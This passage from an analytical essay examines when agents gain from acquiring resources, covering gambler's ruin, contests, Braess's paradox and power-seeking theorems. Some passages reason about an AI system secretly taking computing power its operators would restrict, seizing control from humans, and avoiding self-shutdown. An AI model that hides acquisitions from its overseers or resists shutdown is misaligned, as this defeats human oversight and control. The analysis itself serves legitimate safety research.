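This is the standard formula for the *gambler's ruin* problem. It assumes that the agent goes on trading forever unless it is ruined:

| Reserve (k) | w = 0.55 | w = 0.51 | w = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 67% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 45% | 100% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 20% | 100% |

Suppose an agent values avoiding ruin at 1,000,000 and loses 1 for each unit of reserve it holds. With w at 0.55, it should hold 61 units. With w at 0.51, its advantage is smaller, so it should hold 265. If w is 0.5 or less, any finite reserve will eventually run out, so holding one only delays ruin.

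### Agents that choose their own risks

Unlike the trading agent, the agents in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) can choose their bets. At each step, an agent chooses an action with a random reward. Gains add to its budget and losses reduce it. If the budget reaches zero, the process stops and the agent collects nothing more. The agent maximizes its total expected reward over a fixed number of steps and has no built-in attitude to risk.

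Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The user leaves when the goodwill runs out. With 10 units left, the assistant can lose at most 10, however bad its answer is. The last column shows what it expects to gain if only one round remains:

| Action | Possible results | Average reward | With 10 left and one round to go |
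|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the extreme answer, although the moderate one has a higher average reward. If many rounds remain, it asks for more detail until it has built up some goodwill, because it could otherwise lose the later rewards. With plenty of goodwill, it gives the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Under certain conditions, agents with a small budget play safe when many steps remain and take risks when few do. With a large enough budget, they choose the action with the best average reward.

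An agent therefore has good reason to build up a reserve early in a long task, but only until the reserve exceeds the most it could lose in the remaining rounds. If the agent can lose at most 100 per round and has five rounds left, a budget of more than 500 makes ruin impossible, and a larger one would not change its choices.

A larger budget can reduce what the agent expects to gain. Suppose it has one round left and can either take 1 for certain or toss a coin to win 10 or lose 10, though it can't lose more than it has. With a budget of 1, the toss gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on average. With a budget of 5, it gains only 2.5, because the agent has more to lose. An agent with 5 units that cares only about further rewards would therefore want to throw away 4 of them before the toss, if this didn't count as a loss. An agent that cares about its final holdings would keep them, since it would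 end with 7.5 on average instead of 5.5.

The agent's owner may have to pay for damage beyond the agent's budget. Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't help, because an assistant with 10 units left can still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the owner has to make a safe alternative more attractive. In the last round, the owner would do this by raising the reward for asking for more detail above 9.

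The researchers also had five language models play a coin game. Each model started with 1 dollar, and in each round it could take 1 dollar for certain or toss a coin to win or lose 10. With ten rounds to play, all five took the safe dollar first. With three rounds, tossing the coin is the best first move, and the three models designed to reason at length (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it. When the researchers told these three to answer quickly, they took the safe dollar.

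Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative illustration, not statistical evidence. A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In its ten-round calculation, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro counts a full loss of 10 dollars in the last round even when its budget is smaller, so it ignores the limit on losses that makes the coin attractive. The theory is also limited because it assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that always finds the best strategy.

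### Risky cheap lunches

In the Bit Universe with losses, an agent that didn't care about a region lost nothing when an attempt to get energy from it failed. The result changes if the agent has to risk something it needs elsewhere.

Suppose an agent has one generator, which it needs for a plan worth 10. Each extra generator would add 1. The agent can lend its generator to a region it doesn't care about, which will return either three generators or none, with equal probability, before the plan begins. Lending raises the expected number of generators from 1 to 1.5, but it lowers expected utility from 10 to 6, because three generators are worth 12 to the agent and none are worth 0. The agent should keep its generator unless the chance of getting three back is more than five sixths.

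Lending passes the test for a cheap lunch on average, but the proofs by Benson-Tilsen and Soares require the agent's pool to always contain everything it would have held without the cheap lunch. For the theorems to hold, a cheap lunch must return every resource it uses, at every step and in every possible outcome. What the agent does in the region must also not affect chance events elsewhere.

The extra yield can still be uncertain. If the region always returned the generator and added a second generator one time in ten, the agent's expected utility would rise to 10.1. Theorem 2 would then hold for expected utility, provided the agent can see what it has received before deciding how to use it. Few real-world attempts to take resources are guaranteed to lose nothing, so the theorems don't cover most of them.

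An agent may still take such risks if it has a spare generator. With two generators, it gets 11 by keeping both. If it lends one on the original terms, it ends up with either four generators, worth 13, or one, worth 10, for an average of 11.5, so lending is the better choice. The same gamble was a bad idea for an agent with one generator because it had no spare. Having more resources can therefore make an agent more willing to risk some of them to get more.

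A minimum requirement can have the same effect. If the plan is worth nothing with fewer than three generators, an agent with only one gains nothing by keeping it. Lending it gives the agent an even chance of completing the plan, which is worth 5.

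## Resources that waste away before they are taken

Resources can waste away before anyone takes them, as snow melts on a hill or fruit rots on a tree. Worn-out sensors and broken pumps, by contrast, reduce what an agent already holds. Losses at the source can be a reason to acquire things sooner, even though losses in storage are a reason to wait.

### Storing now or taking later

Suppose an agent will need water in ten weeks. It can collect snow from a hill today and keep the water in a tank, or leave the snow until it needs it. The tank loses a share δ of its water each week, and the hill loses a share λ of its snow. After T weeks, 100 litres become:

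- 100 × (1 − δ)^T if the agent stores them now
- 100 × (1 − λ)^T if it leaves them on the hill

If the tank loses 1% of its water a week (δ) and the snow on the hill loses 5% (λ), the tank still holds about 90 litres after ten weeks, while the snow left on the hill would yield only 60. The agent should therefore collect the snow now. If the tank leaks and loses 8% a week, it will hold only 43 litres, and the agent should leave the snow where it is. In general, collecting early saves more of the resource when δ is smaller than λ.

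The effort of collecting can reverse this, because an agent that waits spends no effort on snow that melts in the meantime. If collecting a litre takes effort equal to 80% of the litre's value to the agent, collecting all the snow now gains it the equivalent of about 10 litres (90 − 80). Waiting gains it 12 (60 − 48), even though the hill loses more than the tank.

Whether the agent has reason to hurry also depends on how much it needs. If it needs only 50 litres, it can wait, because there will still be 60 on the hill.

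### Rivals

Suppose there is also a 5% chance each week that someone else takes all the snow. On average, this has the same effect as faster melting. The expected amount left after ten weeks falls from 60 litres to 36, so even the leaky tank, which would still hold 43, is better than waiting. This is where Omohundro's point about taking resources before others do enters the comparison. This result assumes that the tank is easier to guard than the hill. If a rival could empty either one just as easily, the agent would again only need to compare δ with λ.

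Two agents with leaky tanks can push each other into a race. If both wait, they share the 60 litres that remain. If only one waits, the other takes everything. The table shows how many litres the first agent ends up with:

| First agent | Second agent waits | Second agent collects now |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 30 | 0 |
| Collects now | 43 | 22 |

Each agent does better by collecting now, whatever the other does, so both end up with 22 litres when they could have had 30. They lose the other 8 litres by collecting too early, without any fighting. They could prevent this by agreeing to share the snow later, if they could enforce the agreement.

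### Unused starlight

The largest unclaimed resources are in space. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, describes suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and estimates the loss. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computing operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second. The supercluster could then support about 10^38 simulated people at a time, so each century of delay loses about that many lives. With biological people, at 10 billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second. These figures assume that people would use the energy as it arrives, so they don't include storage losses.

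How quickly a star wastes away as a resource depends on how the agent can use it. An agent that can only collect starlight loses everything the star emitted before the agent arrived. But stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, as Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Dropping matter into a black hole would convert 5.7% of its mass into light, though this poses its own engineering problems. An agent that could do this would lose very little by arriving late, since a burnt-out star could still provide more than fifty times the energy it had emitted as light.

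### Galaxies moving out of reach

The accelerating expansion of space puts more and more galaxies permanently out of our reach, even for something sent at the speed of light. Ord calls the part of the universe we can still reach the *affectable universe*. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put its edge at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light).

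About three galaxies slip out of reach each year, but this is only one part in 5 billion of the total:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but about 55 galaxies |

Ord concludes that this is "not really" a reason to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Better spacecraft could justify a much longer wait. Reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a spacecraft that is 1% faster reaches about 3% more galaxies, roughly the share lost to 150 million years of delay. These figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

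The table also leaves out what happens to a galaxy after settlers reach it. Ord mentions elsewhere that settlements can die out or drift in their values until they no longer serve the original aims. Suppose settling a galaxy early adds a risk of one in a billion per year that the agent loses it in one of these ways. That is five times the rate at which galaxies move out of reach, so an agent with no immediate use for the galaxy should wait before settling it.

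Rivals could greatly increase the losses from delay. If each galaxy had a one in a million chance per year of being taken by someone else, the agent would expect to lose 1% of the galaxies it could reach in 10,000 years. Cosmic expansion alone would take about 50 million years to cause the same loss. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilization would limit our own future expansion to some extent. Faster spacecraft would help us only up to a point, beyond which the other civilization's head start would outweigh the gain.

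Waiting until we see another civilization before setting out is also risky. Ord calculates that a civilization expanding towards us at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to us when we first saw it.

### Should an agent hurry, and would it?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that standard utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should prioritize safety over speed, despite the huge losses from delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses only a small fraction of what they offer, while extinction loses all of it. He concludes that reducing the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. This may be why writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never expanding at all, a usage that EA Forum's *Astronomical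 waste* notes.

Bostrom finds a stronger case for speed in "person-affecting" utilitarianism, which is mainly concerned with people who exist now or will exist anyway. If new technology could keep people alive long enough to benefit from space settlement, some of them will die for each year the technology is delayed. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe.

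To predict what a particular agent will do, we also need to know its goals, especially how much it discounts the future. The Virgo cluster, the nearest galaxy cluster to ours, is 50 million light years away, so reaching it would take at least 50 million years. To an agent with a discount rate of 1% a year, anything that happens there is worth less than its value today divided by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. Such an agent won't race to collect distant galaxies, no matter how many are moving out of reach.

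Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, predicts that an advanced civilization would expand rapidly, build structures around stars to capture their energy, and use that energy to push the stars towards home before they move out of reach. If the civilization could travel at a tenth of the speed of light and turn nearly all the captured energy into motion, it would have several thousand times as much starlight available in 30 billion years as it would have otherwise. Hooper does not specify how it would move the stars.

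A captured star keeps burning. By Hooper's formula, a star with twice the Sun's mass lasts less than 2 billion years, so it would often burn out on the way home. Very light stars last much longer, but many are too dim to propel themselves there in time. The best targets have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass.

*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) proposes moving the civilization to the stars instead, which is like leaving the snow on the hill and going to live beside it. Gravity already holds huge numbers of stars together in rich galaxy clusters, and the smallest of them will burn for up to ten trillion years.

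Hooper assumes that an advanced civilization will try to maximize its usable energy, and he calls this assumption modest. It is very close to assuming that agents acquire without limit, so his calculation shows how such an agent would behave but not whether agents will be like that. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) similarly assumes that a civilization keeps expanding until it meets another one or cosmic acceleration prevents it from going further. The paper counts only the cost of launching the first spacecraft and leaves out upkeep and failures along the way.

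### Gather now, compute later

An agent that gathers resources early may have reason to wait before using them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that we see no aliens because early civilizations have collected resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

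The argument relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures in principle, but they still need some to correct errors. The universe's background radiation is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its minimum temperature, around 10^30 times colder. If a computer has to release its heat into this background, each unit of energy will then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures. Converting the Earth's mass to energy could then power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would today.

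The cooling of the universe is by itself a reason to use energy later, but not to gather it sooner, because energy still in a distant star becomes more useful at the same rate as energy in storage. The reasons to gather early are that galaxies move out of reach and rivals may take them.

The wait also requires storage that loses almost nothing. A gain of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years averages about one part in 20 billion per year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly losses, the risk of theft and the discount rate add up to less than that. A store that lost one part in 10 billion each year would shrink by a factor of about 10^61 during the wait, far more than the gain.

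Sandberg and colleagues believe the losses are small enough to accept. They estimate that a typical star loses about 0.07% of its mass by shining. Large galaxies probably lose less than 4% of the gas that flows out of them, because dark matter holds it back. Some losses are larger but not worth preventing. For example, galaxies lose matter when they collide, but moving one out of the way would use up nearly all its ordinary matter, unless a civilization could also use dark matter as fuel.

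Bringing distant matter home would use up most of it. By one estimate, a civilization that expanded at nearly the speed of light could bring back only 7.7% of the mass it could reach. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster, so bringing it back could be worthwhile if the alternative was to lose everything.

They also assume the civilization can defend its territory while it sleeps, using automatic guards and spare copies of important equipment. On discounting, they suggest that a dormant civilization might care only about the time it experiences, in which case a trillion years of sleep would count as an instant.

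If Sandberg and colleagues are right about cooling, an agent with limited needs may have less reason to expand. It could stay home and wait until its own small supply was enough. They mention this possibility in a footnote, but warn that it is risky because more expansive civilizations may be around.

### Is there any reason to wait?

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis gets the physics wrong, because a computer doesn't have to release its heat into the background radiation. The universe today is full of matter at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power a machine that erases bits, with the waste heat going into the cold object. The civilization can keep erasing bits until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number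 of bits it can erase this way doesn't depend on how cold the background is, so it gains nothing by waiting.

In their view, waiting starts to make sense only when the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. It can then gain only from the difference between its matter and the background. If its matter is x times as hot as the background, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to:

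x − 1 − ln x

Suppose the matter and the background start at the same temperature, and the background temperature then halves ten times. A civilization that uses the difference after every halving gets about 0.3 units each time, or 3 in total. One that waits until the end gets about 1,016. Waiting at this stage therefore yields far more, provided the matter is well insulated, but Bennett and colleagues say they have not dealt with the ultimate limits of insulation. They also warn that their model treats the background as an infinite heat sink, and that a more realistic model could undermine both sides' conclusions.

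Both sides agree that a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should gather resources early. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling background is another reason to control as much of the universe as possible. Even matter that is now useless as an energy source could be made into insulated containers for background radiation, which would give the civilization another place to put its waste heat.

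## When acquiring more leaves an agent worse off

A civilization that gathers galaxies early also has to manage and guard them, and its neighbours may react. The inequality for feasible sets leaves out such problems because it assumes that the agent can ignore what it doesn't need, that its old options keep their value, that getting the resource involves no loss, that the surroundings stay the same, and that the agent picks its best option. Each assumption can fail even for a resource that never wears out.

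### Time and attention

Suppose a beekeeper works 40 hours a week. Each hive takes her an hour a week to inspect and guard, and she spends the rest of her time selling honey. Her weekly income in euros is the number of hives multiplied by the hours left for selling. With 10 hives she earns 10 × 30 = 300 euros, and with 20 she earns 400. With 30 she earns 300 again, and with 40 she earns nothing because she has no time left to sell honey.

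Getting a hive also takes time. If she has 19 hives, a twentieth raises her weekly income from 399 euros to 400. If finding and moving it takes five hours, she loses 95 euros in sales that week, and the extra euro a week takes almost two years to make up for the loss.

She could hire a helper, and an AI system in her position might run a second copy of itself. But the helper needs wages, the copy needs computing power, and somebody has to coordinate the work.

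Suppose a beekeeper has 20 hives and a neighbour leaves her 10 more. She loses nothing as long as she can ignore them. But if the law requires owners to inspect every hive for disease, and nobody will take the extra ones, she has no free disposal, and the gift lowers her income from 400 euros to 300.

### Is the Earth worth stripping?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it "whenever doing so yields net resources", so the region is safe only if stripping it would use at least as many resources as it provides. They doubt that this would protect the Earth, since it has so much energy to offer.

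Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures for a square metre of land come to about 2.8 kilowatt-hours a day from sunlight, plus 28 from biomass that the agent can collect only once. The biomass equals ten days of sunlight, so nearly all the lasting value is in the sunlight. Suppose a square metre of solar panel converts a fifth of that sunlight into electricity and takes 500 kilowatt-hours to build and install. It generates that much in about two and a half years, and about ten times as much if it lasts 25 years. If the agent gives up nothing but energy, Benson-Tilsen and Soares are clearly right.

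But the agent may also be short of panels. A panel in space near the Earth that always faces the Sun receives roughly ten times as much sunlight as one on the ground. If launching panels takes few resources but the agent can't make enough of them, it loses energy by installing a panel on land instead of in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply to Tipler, that the agent would strip the Earth *as well*, is therefore correct only if the agent has spare panels. Otherwise, it should leave the land alone until it does, which may not take long if it can use the energy to build more factories.

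Their other evidence is how readily humans have drawn a surplus from the biosphere, but humans did this mostly at the expense of plants and animals, which can't organize a defence. An AI system would be taking land from people, who can. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give figures for the energy the system would gain, but not for what it would lose in overcoming resistance. A system much more powerful than humanity might lose little, while a weaker one might lose too much for the attempt to be worthwhile.

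### An option to give in

A resource can also hurt an agent by changing what others do. Suppose a ferry company runs two boats to an island and has the route to itself. A rival is thinking of starting a service. If it does, the company can yield by moving one boat to another route, or fight by keeping both boats where they are. Their yearly profits in millions are:

| What happens | Company | Rival |
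|---|---|---|
| The rival stays away | 3 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the company yields | 1 | 1 |
| The rival enters and the company fights | 0 | −1 |

If the company has no permit for any other route, it can't yield. The rival would lose money by entering, so it stays away and the company earns 3 million a year. Now suppose the authorities give the company a free permit for a second route. If the rival enters, the company does better by yielding, which earns it 1 million rather than 0. The rival foresees this and enters, so the company earns 2 million a year less than it did without the permit.

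The company can't solve this by planning to ignore the permit, because it will want to use the permit as soon as the rival arrives. It has to tear up the permit beforehand, in a way that the rival can see and the company can't reverse.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that money, physical strength and the ability to withstand losses are "by no means universal advantages" for a negotiator, since freedom may only be "freedom to capitulate". Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, because a driver who did would be worth threatening. Schelling also describes "coercive deficiency", in which an organization uses up its yearly budget early so that its need for more money becomes impossible to refuse. It would have a weaker case if it had money left over.

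In another of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse.

Such a commitment fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or pays the third party to cancel it. If the seller has already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale and both lose.

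*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists resource acquisition among the instrumental goals that many agents share, but notes exceptions when other agents' actions depend on an agent's goals or other properties. For example, an agent may want to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it. The ferry permit is a similar case, but it involves a resource rather than a goal.

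*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that could seize control from humans. A takeover is worthwhile for the system only if the resulting losses are below some threshold, and humans who see that it is worthwhile have reason to shut the system down first. A resource that reduces those losses could therefore get the system shut down, although Saklakov assumes that any attempted takeover succeeds.

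### Contests

Suppose two companies want a mining licence that is worth 100 to either of them. If neither can influence the decision, the government tosses a coin and each company expects to gain 50. Now suppose that both can lobby, and that a company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on lobbying. If it spends *a* and its rival spends *b*, its expected gain is:

100 × a/(a + b) − a

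One more unit of spending adds 100 × b/(a + b)² to the company's expected winnings, so it should keep spending until this gain falls to 1. If both companies do so, each spends 25. They still have an even chance of winning, but each now expects to net 25 instead of 50. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning neither company can do better by changing only its own spending. A company that spent nothing while its rival spent 25 would certainly lose.

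Economists often use this model, which comes from Gordon Tullock's work. According to *The Rent-Seeking Society*, a collection of his papers, Tullock argued that companies hoping for a monopoly will spend resources competing for it politically. The losses can approach the full value of the prize. For a prize worth 100 and *n* equal rivals, total spending in the model is 100 × (n − 1)/n, so ten rivals spend 90 between them and each nets 1, instead of the 10 it would net if none of them spent anything. Contestants may spend even more, and *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (2022) lists explanations such as impulsivity, systematic mistakes and the pleasure of winning.

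Adding ways to compete can leave both sides worse off. Hausken (2016) studies contests in which each side can use several kinds of effort, and finds that both sides may prefer to exclude one kind but still use it in equilibrium.

Being able to lobby leaves the two mining companies worse off, but extra money for both leaves them no better or worse off. Suppose each has only 5 in the bank. Each spends all 5 on lobbying and ends up with 50 on average. If both receive another 20, each spends the full 25 and still ends up with 50. If only one company receives the 20, it ends up with about 85 on average, and its rival with 22. Each company therefore has a strong reason to get the money, even though neither gains if both succeed.

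### A road that slows everyone down

*On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), a translation of Dietrich Braess's 1968 German paper, shows that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. In its example, drivers choose between two routes. Each has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes per unit of traffic, and a wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per unit. One route starts with its narrow road and the other with its wide road. If 6 units of traffic divide evenly between the routes, each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

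Suppose the city builds a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The link takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every unit of traffic on it. The first driver to try it needs only about 70 minutes, so others follow and the narrow roads fill up. In equilibrium, each of the three routes carries 2 units, and every trip takes 92 minutes. The old routes are still open, but they are slower than before because of the extra traffic on their narrow roads.

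The effect of the link depends on how much traffic there is:

| Units of traffic | Minutes without the link | Minutes with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 52 |
| 6 | 83 | 92 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 |

In light traffic the link helps everyone, and in very heavy traffic nobody uses it, so it does harm only at levels in between. Because travel times here rise linearly with traffic, a new road can't raise total travel time in equilibrium by more than a third.

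*Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) describes an example in which a new bridge increases the travel time of 40 drivers from 65 to 80. A driver who went back to an old route while the others kept using the bridge would need 85, so a driver can't avoid the delay by staying off the bridge.

A single planner who directed all the traffic could send nobody along the new road, and every trip would again take 83 minutes. The inequality for feasible sets therefore holds for the planner but not for an individual driver, who can't choose everyone's route. An AI system that controlled every car would be in the planner's position, while thousands of separate systems, each trying to get its own passenger home, would be in the drivers'.

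In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents based on the language model GPT-4o play a similar game, choosing routes over 40 rounds. In equilibrium, each agent lost 300 points per trip without a connecting bridge and 360 with it. When the agents received a short summary of their own past choices and of how much better they could have done, an average of 17.7 out of 18 took the bridge, compared with 14.8 in an earlier experiment with human players.

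*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) reports that Braess's paradox is neither rare nor anomalous under realistic assumptions, and that researchers have observed it in New York, Boston and Seoul.

### Bad choices

A new option can harm an agent even when no other agents are involved. Suppose an agent can have 10 for certain and then gains a second option worth 5. Half the time it judges the new option correctly and takes the 10. The other half, it thinks the option is worth 13 and chooses it. Its average payoff falls from 10 to 7.5. With two such options, each misjudged independently, the average falls to 6.25, and with five it falls to about 5.2.

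This can happen even if the agent isn't optimistic. If it instead misjudges the option as 13 half the time and −3 the other half, its estimates are correct on average, but it still chooses the option whenever it overestimates its value, and still gets 7.5.

An agent that knew about its own errors could do better. In this example, it should ignore any estimate of 13 and take the option worth 10. If some options that look like 13 really are worth 13 and the rest are worth 5, it should choose one only if more than five eighths of them are worth 13.

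Goodyear and colleagues found that extra information can also lead to worse choices. In their game without the bridge, the average cost of a trip is lowest, at 300, when the agents split evenly between two roads. Some agents received a summary of earlier rounds, while others received the full transcript, including their own previous answers. In an average round, the emptier road carried about 40% of the agents when they received summaries, but only about 15% when they received transcripts. A split of 15% to 85% raises the average cost to about 344.

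The researchers also measured *regret*, the difference between what an agent got and what it could have got by choosing the other road that round. Regret was four to five times as high with the transcripts. An ideal agent would have ignored anything unhelpful in them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle long histories better. In the game with the bridge, agents with transcripts generally did better as a group than those with summaries, because more of them failed to take the bridge.

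Even an agent that judges every option correctly needs time to examine them. Suppose options have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and examining one subtracts 1 from the agent's total. The best of *n* options is worth 100 × n/(n + 1) on average. An agent that decides in advance how many to examine should choose nine, which gives it 90 − 9 = 81. If it examines 50, it gets about 48, and if it examines 100, it loses about 1. Having 100 options available therefore hurts an agent that examines them all, but not one that stops at nine.

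### Getting and having

One defence of the original claim is that acquiring resources can do harm but having them can't. Singh (2022), in *A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama*, illustrates the intuition with Mark Twain's story of a prince who changes places with a poor boy. The prince can put on rags without anyone's permission, but the pauper can't become a prince without the prince's help.

We can test this defence by supposing that the agent receives each resource or option as a gift, so that it loses nothing by acquiring it:

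| Gift | Does it still hurt? | How to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra hives | Only if the beekeeper has to look after them | Let her ignore them |
| A ferry permit | Yes, if the rival knows about it | Keep it secret or destroy it first |
| The ability to lobby, for both companies | Yes | A binding agreement not to lobby |
| A new road | Yes, in moderate traffic | Control over all the drivers |
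| An option worth 5 | Yes, on average | Correct for errors of judgement |

The defence works for the time the beekeeper spends finding hives and the energy used to build solar panels, but not for the ferry company, which is worse off with the permit however it got it. The prince's rags protect him only if nobody recognizes him, since a kidnapper who recognizes him will still demand a royal ransom.

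*On Information Controls* (2026) points out that the harm in the road example also occurs when the link already exists and drivers simply learn about it. In its version, learning about the link raises the cost of each trip from 1.5 to 2. The drivers have arguably acquired information, but they did nothing to get it and can't undo the harm by ignoring it.

### True by definition?

A defender could reply that the permit isn't a resource for the ferry company, because the company can't safely ignore it. If something counts as a resource only if an agent can ignore it without any loss, including loss from other agents' reactions, then it is true by definition that resources never hurt an agent that chooses well. We would have to find out whether having a permit or a data centre could hurt the agent before we could call it a resource.

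The permit is a resource under the original, broader definition because it makes a new action available. Under that definition, the claim that resources never leave an agent worse off is false without further conditions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's phrase "net resources" raises a similar problem. If the costs include time, risk, retaliation and lost trade, it is almost trivial that an agent indifferent to a region will take from it whenever the gain is worth more than the costs, because that is what maximizing utility means. To predict what the agent will do to the Earth, we need estimates of those costs.

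The claim is still useful when we state its conditions separately. If an agent that chooses well gives something up to avoid a resource, at least one of the other conditions must have failed. For example, when a ferry company tears up a valuable permit in public, we should look for a rival who is watching. The claim applies best to an agent without rivals because it has no one to provoke, although it may still lack time or make mistakes.

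The conditions also help predict how an agent will respond when the harm depends on others finding out. Suppose an AI system could use more computing power, but its operators would restrict the system if they noticed. It can avoid this by leaving the extra power alone or by taking it secretly. Taking it secretly will serve the system's goals better if the risk of discovery is small enough and nothing in those goals counts against deception.

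## Whether most goals call for acquisition without limit

Surplus hives and unwanted permits can leave an agent worse off, but only in particular circumstances. The broader fear about AI systems is that an agent with almost any goal would keep acquiring resources. Nobody can check every goal individually, so researchers have looked for proofs that cover most goals at once.

### Power as an average over goals

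*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved the best-known results of this kind. The paper's agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each one. A *reward function* lists these rewards and represents the agent's final goal. The agent always follows the strategy with the highest discounted total reward.

They define power in a state s as the average, over many reward functions, of the best value the agent could attain from there:

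power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction at the front converts the remaining total into a reward per step.

Suppose a robot by a lake can either switch itself off permanently or go to the beach, after which it can no longer switch itself off. From the beach it can walk to the forest and back, or stay in either place. Being off, the beach and the forest each have a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that has switched itself off gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. A robot on the beach can pick the better of two places, which is worth 2/3 on average. With n places to choose from, its power would be n/(n + 1).

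This average rises more slowly with each added place. A second place adds about 0.17 to the robot's power, but an eleventh adds less than 0.01. Turner and colleagues also prove that power can't exceed the average value of the highest reward anywhere. An agent that can go anywhere in one step and stay there already has this maximum power.

### The symmetry argument

An average over reward functions depends on which ones are included. If they all reward only the switched-off state, that state has the most power. Tarsney dealt with this by drawing goals at random, but Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards.

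For example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 5 for being off, 2 for the beach and 1 for the forest, so it does best by switching itself off. If we swap the rewards for being off and for the beach, it does best by staying on. The same swap turns any reward function that favours switching off into one that favours staying on. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three states, and switching off is best in only two of them.

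The argument works whenever, after relabelling the states, the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can't reach those futures in any other way. At least as many rearrangements of any reward function then favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues call the necessary symmetries hard to satisfy.

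### Far-sighted agents

Much less symmetry is necessary if the agent doesn't discount the future. Such an agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, which depends only on how it divides its time between states in the long run. We can call each possible division a *long-run option*.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the agent's remaining options, then most far-sighted agents do at least as well in the larger set. "Most" again refers to rearrangements of a reward function. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies stays in a single "game over" state forever, while a living player has thousands of long-run options. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore better for most reward functions, even though most look nothing like the game's usual score.

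The theorem covers only agents that don't discount. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gives a far-sighted agent more power also gives more power to an agent whose γ is close enough to 1. But Turner and colleagues leave the connection between optimal behavior at γ = 1 and optimal behavior just below it to future work.

Gaining power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three places where the agent can stay, and another leads directly to two of them. The first route gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is best for only a third of random reward functions, because an agent that prefers either of the two places on the second route should go there directly.

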